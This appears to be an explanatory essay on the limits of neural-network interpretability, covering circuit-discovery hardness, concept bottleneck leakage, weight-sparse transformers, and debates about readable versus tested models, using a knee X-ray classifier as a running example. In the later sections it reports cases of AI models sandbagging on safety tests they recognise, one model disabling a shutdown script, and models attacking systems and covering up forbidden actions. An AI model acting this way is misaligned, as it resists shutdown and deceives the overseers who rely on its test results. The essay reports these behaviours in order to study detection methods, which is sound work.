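Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better program could always find the small circuits in a network. Good algorithms often avoid checking every possibility, so the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets of a 512-unit layer don't by themselves make the task infeasible. They showed how to turn problems already known to be hard into networks whose small circuits reveal the solutions. A program that quickly found such circuits in every network would also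 solve all those problems quickly, which nearly all computer scientists believe is impossible.

The task is NP-complete even when the circuit has to reproduce the network's answer for only one input. It is probably harder when the circuit has to work for all inputs, since even checking a single candidate may then be difficult. The task remains hard for shallow networks, and no fast program can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of units.

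More modest questions are easy to answer. Adolfi and colleagues define a "quasi-minimal" circuit as one that reproduces the answer and contains at least one unit whose removal changes it. Suppose the 512 units are removed one after another, in any order. If the full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, some removal must turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a program can find such a removal in nine tests by repeatedly halving the range. The units left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit, though it may still contain many unnecessary units. It is also easy to find every unit that exceeds a threshold on all of the engineer's tagged films and none of her untagged ones.

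Checking for backups is hard in general because units may matter only in combination. It becomes feasible if the engineer has a short list of candidate units, since 20 units have only about a million combinations.

### Many explanations for one small network

The toy network also has two different circuits that compute *b*: unit 1 alone, or units 2 and 4 together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks trained in the ordinary way. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to try every circuit.

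They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers when the rest of the network was deleted. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that matched its activations. They found 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways to compute the answer:

1. Check that at least one input is true, and that they are not both true.
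2. Check for "*A* but not *B*" and for "*B* but not *A*", and accept either.

They searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. To test each match, they changed those neurons and compared the result with that of making the same change in the algorithm. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total. Researchers who had tried only one algorithm could have published it as the network's method.

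This is a finding about particular networks, not a theorem. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Work on sparse autoencoders gives little reason to expect this, because their dictionaries vary from one training run to the next.

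Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. One could instead accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This may be enough for the knee engineer. If all the explanations reproduce the classifier's outputs with and without the tag, they must imply the same answer about whether the tag changes the diagnosis. They can still differ on the steps in between, which matters if she wants to repair the network or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar films.

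### A map flexible enough to match anything

When a network's features are spread over many units, researchers compare it with an algorithm by training an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They run the network on two inputs, swap the value of one variable between the runs, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish. If the output consistently matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

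Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task can then match any network that performs it, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer produces every possible output.
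- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Because no two inputs share the same activations, the map can work like a huge lookup table. It identifies the input from its activations, computes whatever variable the algorithm uses, and after a swap selects activations that produce the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task on its own.

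Their experiments went further than the theorem, using the recipient-naming task from the GPT-2 patching experiment and an algorithm that depended on the order of the names. With a flexible map, even language models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly, although they could not do the task. The match broke down when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data, so testing on really new material offers some protection.

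Allowing only linear maps also prevents the trivial match, but researchers may then miss anything the network represents nonlinearly. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement after interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. The patches that worked through a dormant route are a small example of this problem.

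Lin and Liu propose that interpretability researchers adopt a practice from econometrics. A paper that makes a causal claim would have to list the assumptions under which its evidence supports only that claim, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they failed. Ambiguous evidence would still fit more than one explanation, but readers would know which assumptions the result depends on.

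### Cues too rare to turn up

Most methods in this field work from activations, so they can only find what happens on the inputs someone runs. Suppose a cue affects one input in ten million, and an inspector records activations for a million random inputs. The chance that the cue appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

| Inputs inspected | Chance that the cue appears at least once |
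|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

A method would probably need more than one example of a cue. If the cue appeared once in ten million inputs and the method needed 100 examples to learn a direction for it, the inspector would need about a billion inputs. Yet the cue would appear about 100 times a day in a system that handles a billion requests a day. No analysis of the recorded activations can make up for missing examples, but an inspector who has some idea of what to look for can search for rare inputs or create them.

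Examining the weights may get round this, because the weights that detect a tag exist even if no film shows one. Researchers have read a complete algorithm from the weights of very small networks. In larger networks, methods that split the weights into components, such as VPD, may miss components that rarely matter. Cryptographic constructions can also hide a network's dependence on a cue from any inspector with realistic computing power, even one who has all the weights.

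Formal verification uses the weights to prove statements about infinitely many inputs. For example, if a pixel *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then ReLU(2*x* − 1) must lie between 0 and 0.2, and a program can carry such bounds forward from layer to layer. Hadad and colleagues used this to find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every small change to a given set of images. They put a copy of the circuit beside the network, fed both the same input and used a verifier to prove a bound on the difference between the outputs.

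On four small image classifiers, only 9.5–46.5% of the circuits from an ordinary search stayed close throughout these regions. All the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for an ordinary search. The guarantee covers only images very similar to the originals, so it would not cover the same film with a tag added. Verifiers also cannot yet handle the largest models.

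### Are ordinary networks as bad as the worst case?

A theorem about all possible networks may depend on strange ones that training never produces. This objection applies most strongly to the result of Sutter and colleagues. In their experiments, the success of linear maps roughly followed how well the language model did the task, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. They suspect this favours linear representations but could not formalise the intuition.

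*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that it stores in non-linear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes concepts in trained networks as often close to linear but seldom perfectly so. If the features an inspector cares about are also close to linear, she loses little by allowing only linear maps.

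The evidence on circuits is mixed. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easy to find, but they think experiments so far suggest otherwise, because current search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. Hadad and colleagues are more optimistic. Part of their search for the smallest circuit is an NP-complete problem, but one that modern solvers often handle well. In some runs, the team proved that a circuit was as small as possible, though only in small networks.

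The objection is weaker for attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none clearly beat guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the methods might do better with something as large as a tag. The networks for which Méloux and colleagues found many explanations were also trained in the ordinary way. The problem of rare cues does not depend on a worst case, since it would affect even a perfectly readable network.

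### What could automated researchers change?

AI agents already describe neurons and carry out audits, and they may soon do far more of this work than people can. They cannot extract information from an attribution that does not contain it, or establish that one explanation is uniquely right when thousands pass the agreed tests. They could, however, find better tests, or identify properties of trained networks under which the theorems no longer apply.

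Agents can do more to overcome limits on labour, but how much depends on the task. With a thousand times as much labour, they can describe a thousand times as many neurons. A search through every combination of units can include only about ten more units with the same increase, because each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. The search for rare cues falls somewhere in between and depends on the supply of inputs, since an agent can generate 30 million prompts for a language model but a hospital may not have 30 million knee X-rays.

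Human comprehension is a separate limit, because an explanation can be correct and still too long to read. At five seconds per description, reading about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. (Hilton's 0.01% describes the present state of knowledge, not a limit of this kind.)

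An agent could read the whole list and write a summary, but people would have to decide whether to trust the summary. The engineer can easily check a report that the knee classifier relies on a mark in the corner of the film, but can't easily check a report that it relies on no spurious cue. A computer could check a formal proof of that second claim without anyone having to understand the network, but someone would first have to define "spurious" in terms of pixels.

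## Must a network be readable before it is trusted?

Nobody can yet certify that the knee classifier relies on no spurious cue, but hospitals still have to decide whether to use such programs. Some researchers would refuse any network that people cannot read, and build readable ones instead. Others hope to understand ordinary networks fully, while some are content with tools that answer particular questions about them. Still others would judge a network as doctors judge a drug, by how well it works in trials.

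### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to explanations that someone adds to a finished network. If an explanation matched the network on every input, one could use it in the network's place. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the rest, and the user doesn't know which those are. (Even a faulty explanation can be useful, though, if it suggests something to test.)

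Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system with a secret formula. But those rules use a few variables that already mean something. Nobody can write a short list of rules about the pixels of an X-ray, so developers have to build the readable part into the network when it works with images.

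Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this by resizing one hidden layer to have one unit for each of a list of named concepts. They trained each unit to predict its own concept from labels that people had supplied. The rest of the network receives only those units:

concepts = g(image)
label = f(concepts)

For knee X-rays, the researchers used ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. If the design works as intended, the diagnosis can depend only on these concepts and not on a hospital's tag. That would settle the hardest question about the knee classifier, which is whether the list of cues is complete. A doctor who sees that the network has misclassified a mark on the film as a bone spur can also correct the unit for bone spurs, and the network then recalculates the grade. Accuracy improved substantially when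 the researchers simulated such corrections.

They trained the two steps in three ways. In the independent version, *f* learns from the true concept labels, and in the sequential version it learns from the predictions of *g*. In the joint version, both steps learn together by minimising

error in the label + λ × (total error in the concepts)

| Network | Knee grade: typical error | Knee concepts: typical error | Bird species: wrong | Bird attributes: wrong |
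|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |

The knee grade has four levels. The bird task has 200 species and 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The concept figures for the standard networks come from linear probes.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, which supports Rudin, but it raised the error on the bird task by at least 2.4 percentage points. The knee task suited the method unusually well, because radiologists use these same concepts to work out the grade. Many tasks have no such list of concepts, and the method also requires someone to label every concept on thousands of images.

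### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept unit produces a number, and that number can contain information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Suppose the unit for bone spurs gives these readings:

| Film | Reading | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Spur and tag | 0.9 | 1 |
| Spur, no tag | 0.8 | 1 |
| Tag, no spur | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 |

Every rounded reading is correct, so the unit would score 100% on a test of concept accuracy. But the next step can learn to predict arthritis whenever the reading is 0.9 or 0.2, which is exactly when the film has a tag. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same knee and bird tasks, was among the first papers to raise the problem.

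*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the unit's reading, Y is the label, and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose spurs appear on 70% of arthritic films and 30% of healthy ones, while the tag appears on 95% and 5%, as before. Suppose also that spurs and tags are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. Since half the films show arthritis, the diagnosis contains one bit of information. The true spur label supplies 0.12 bits of it and the leaky reading supplies 0.74, so the leak amounts to 0.62 bits.

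Joint training makes leakage more likely, because the error in predicting the label also shapes the concept units. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept error, at only 0.01, so part of the joint version's advantage over the other two bottlenecks may come from leakage.

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the next step uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc fix. Rounding would stop the leak in the table, but it would not help if the spur unit had learned to respond to tags. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a network can learn spurious correlations and still score well on concepts if the validation images are skewed in the same way.

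Another theory is that concepts leak because there are too few of them to hold everything useful for the task. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), some developers therefore add extra unlabelled units. This may reduce the leakage, but it puts units that nobody has named back into the layer. Other designs include a bypass that lets the label depend directly on the image, which defeats the purpose of the bottleneck.

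Even a low leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design, a type the survey lists among the remedies, scored 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts do not explain its answers.

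*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the right answer, and retrain the network. If it still predicts the answer, information must be bypassing the concepts. The paper's new design, which also models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one. An existing design that doesn't use human concept labels leaked strongly. The results are encouraging for networks with complete concept labels, but neither test shows whether the unit for spurs responds to spurs.

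### Transformers with few connections

Nobody has a complete list of concepts for a language model, so researchers at OpenAI tried to make a model readable without one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, setting most of the weights to zero after every training step and keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

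The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

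The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Early in the model, one unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another list. It averages the open brackets over the text so far instead of counting them. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 40 give only 0.05, which could fall below the threshold for "nested". Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to misclassify nested lists when they were long, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the study's best argument for readable networks, because reading the circuit revealed a rule that works on typical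 inputs but fails on others.

Gao and colleagues, however, call these readable models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. At a given size, deleting more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved on both counts, but the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion. Each circuit they explained in detail took a researcher about a day, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

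*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one, with translators between the two models' layers. Their results are preliminary, and as with transcoders, one would have to check that the stand-in reaches its answers in the same way as the ordinary model.

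### The case for full understanding

If readable networks cannot compete, researchers will have to learn to read ordinary ones. Dario Amodei (2025), the head of Anthropic, argues for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants a check-up, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive people or seek power. He argues that testing a model's behaviour is not enough because a deceptive model would also deceive its testers, and he compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists.

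The research behind this hope began with Chris Olah's work on image classifiers. His team at Google and later OpenAI traced how some neurons were built from others, such as a car detector that responds when wheel detectors in earlier layers are active. Researchers at Anthropic set out to do the same for language models, first with single neurons and then with sparse autoencoders and circuits.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million would then be about 3% of the total, and even this figure is doubtful because dictionary entries change between training runs.

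Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, no longer expects the ambitious version to succeed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Cammarata has become more optimistic. He calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands, and reports similarly readable neurons in language models with trillions of parameters.

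Still, an image classifier is a much easier case than a leading language model, and "mostly" does not rule out a rare cue. Amodei's argument that people need to see inside models is stronger than his evidence that they soon will. He saw value in partial progress, writing that each advance makes it possible to diagnose more problems, and he thought it too early for laws requiring such scans.

### Partial tools for particular problems

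An inspector might have to understand a whole network to rule out every fault, but she can find a particular fault with much less understanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reorganised its work around this idea. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that the team had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now starts from a safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, which stands in for that problem and can be studied in today's models.

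Their leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of a set of safety tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda pointed out in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the direction was just the difference between the activations for a pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The increase was a good reason not to believe the 0%, although the 8% is not an exact measure of how the model behaves outside tests, because changing the activations may have affected other things too.

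The team's other main reason was its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent the first half of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning whether they were useful. It learned more by comparing them with simple probes, which performed better.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining the hidden layers. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The researchers suspected from its written reasoning that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

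A proxy task can be a bad substitute for the real problem. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that a tool for describing a model's activations in words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the measured result. But there is some middle ground, because researchers can test such descriptions, as they did by replacing "reward" with "penalty".

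A commenter on the announcement objected more broadly that important discoveries rarely come from starting with a use and working backwards. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that curiosity should guide some of the field's research, though its members disagree about how much. They argue that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical.

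Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, alongside new research on how models think and generalise. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

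DeepMind's team changed its approach largely because older methods had disappointed it, whereas Lindsey stresses new needs. One is to understand what a model is doing without depending on its written reasoning, which may be becoming a poorer guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is to find out what led models to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

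According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group explores somewhat more freely than their own and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end.

Anthropic's announcement came four weeks before the start of 2027, the year named in Amodei's goal. Monitoring and diagnosis also serve that goal and do not require researchers to understand the whole model first, but they give weaker assurance. A partial tool might well help the knee engineer find the tag, but a hospital could not use it to rule out other problems.

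### Trust based on testing

Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations in medicine have also often turned out to be wrong. For these reasons, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation. The experiment with dog-breed classifiers somewhat supports him, since people who saw explanations still hesitated to reject faulty networks.

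In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the effort to reverse-engineer networks. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that no account short enough for a person to grasp could explain them neuron by neuron. They recommend studying large-scale patterns in the activations, which still means looking at the hidden layers and not relying on testing alone.

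The main difficulty for London's view is that test data can contain the same spurious cue as the training data, as the held-out knee films did. His comparison with drugs suggests an answer, because drug trials involve new patients under realistic conditions. The classifier could likewise be tried at the clinic that tags every film, which would quickly expose the fault.

A trial on patients can be good evidence that a classifier is reliable. If it makes no serious error on 3,000 patients, its true error rate is probably below 0.1%, since a classifier with a rate of 0.1% would get through that many patients without a serious error only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate applies only to patients and films like those in the trial, so it may not hold at another clinic, or at the same clinic after it buys a new scanner.

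In some cases the trial itself would be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A readable model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, which was true in the data only because hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same rule and others they couldn't see. The rule would have improved accuracy on held-out data too, since the asthmatic patients there had received the same care. A trial would have exposed the fault only if doctors had sent asthmatic patients home.

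Unlike aspirin, which has the same chemical effect inside and outside a trial, a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers had to correct Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% test score by changing the model's hidden layers.

### What kind of opacity matters?

People who ask for a "transparent" network may have different things in mind. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020):

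- **Algorithmic transparency** means knowing the general rules that a program follows.
- **Structural transparency** means knowing how its code, or a network's weights, carry out those rules.
- **Run transparency** means knowing what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data.

The knee engineer can print every activation for one film. This gives her a good deal of run transparency, but she can still not know that the classifier's rule is to look for a tag.

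Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), adds that opacity depends on who is asking. A patient may want to know why the program gave her this diagnosis, while a regulator may want to know whether the program is fair, and an engineer which units to change. An explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to the others, so there is no single degree of readability that a network must have.

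Some philosophers also doubt that hidden units stand for things in the world. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activations is a representation if it helps produce the output, and deep networks have representations of this kind. In the relational sense, parts of a model correspond to parts of what it describes, as when one term in a simple statistical formula for weight stands for height and another for age.

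A model can be useful even if some of its parts don't represent anything real. Physicists have simulated fluids with imaginary particles that move in steps on a grid. The simulation reproduces how a fluid flows, but nothing in real water corresponds to the grid. Duede argues that deep networks are more like this simulation. Their inputs and outputs stand for real things, but we have no good general reason to believe that their hidden units, layers or weights do. If so, reading these hidden parts as a detailed picture of the world is likely to produce explanations that nobody can confirm or refute.

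This is a warning against assuming a correspondence, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The unit that detected airplanes in photographs is some evidence for one. Training with concept bottlenecks is meant to create the correspondence, but leakage shows how easily this can fail.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. The engineer looking for a spurious cue only needs to know what changes the classifier's output, which she can test by altering the film. A doctor hoping to discover an unknown sign of arthritis in the hidden layers would need the stricter kind of representation.

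### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats many medical devices as high-risk, and a program that diagnoses arthritis from X-rays would normally be one of them. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it properly. They must supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and any known circumstances that could make it unsafe, as well as, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.

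Developers must also document the system's general logic and main design choices for the authorities, but the Act does not require them to say what the hidden units represent. The rule that comes closest to covering the hidden layers lets outside assessors ask for the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable checks on the system have proved insufficient.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions in listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than explaining the network itself. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

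The Act originally set the high-risk duties to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to meet the high-risk transparency requirements. Even under the original dates, a maker of knee classifiers would not have to meet them yet.

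Other duties already apply. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026, developers of chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Under the EU's older data protection law, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a complex mathematical formula does not meet this duty, so a printout of a network's weights presumably would not either.

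Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data for biases that could harm people's health, and take into account the setting in which the system will operate. This is the requirement most likely to expose the hospital's tag. An engineer who compared the hospital's films with the clinic's to meet it might notice the tag without inspecting any hidden units.
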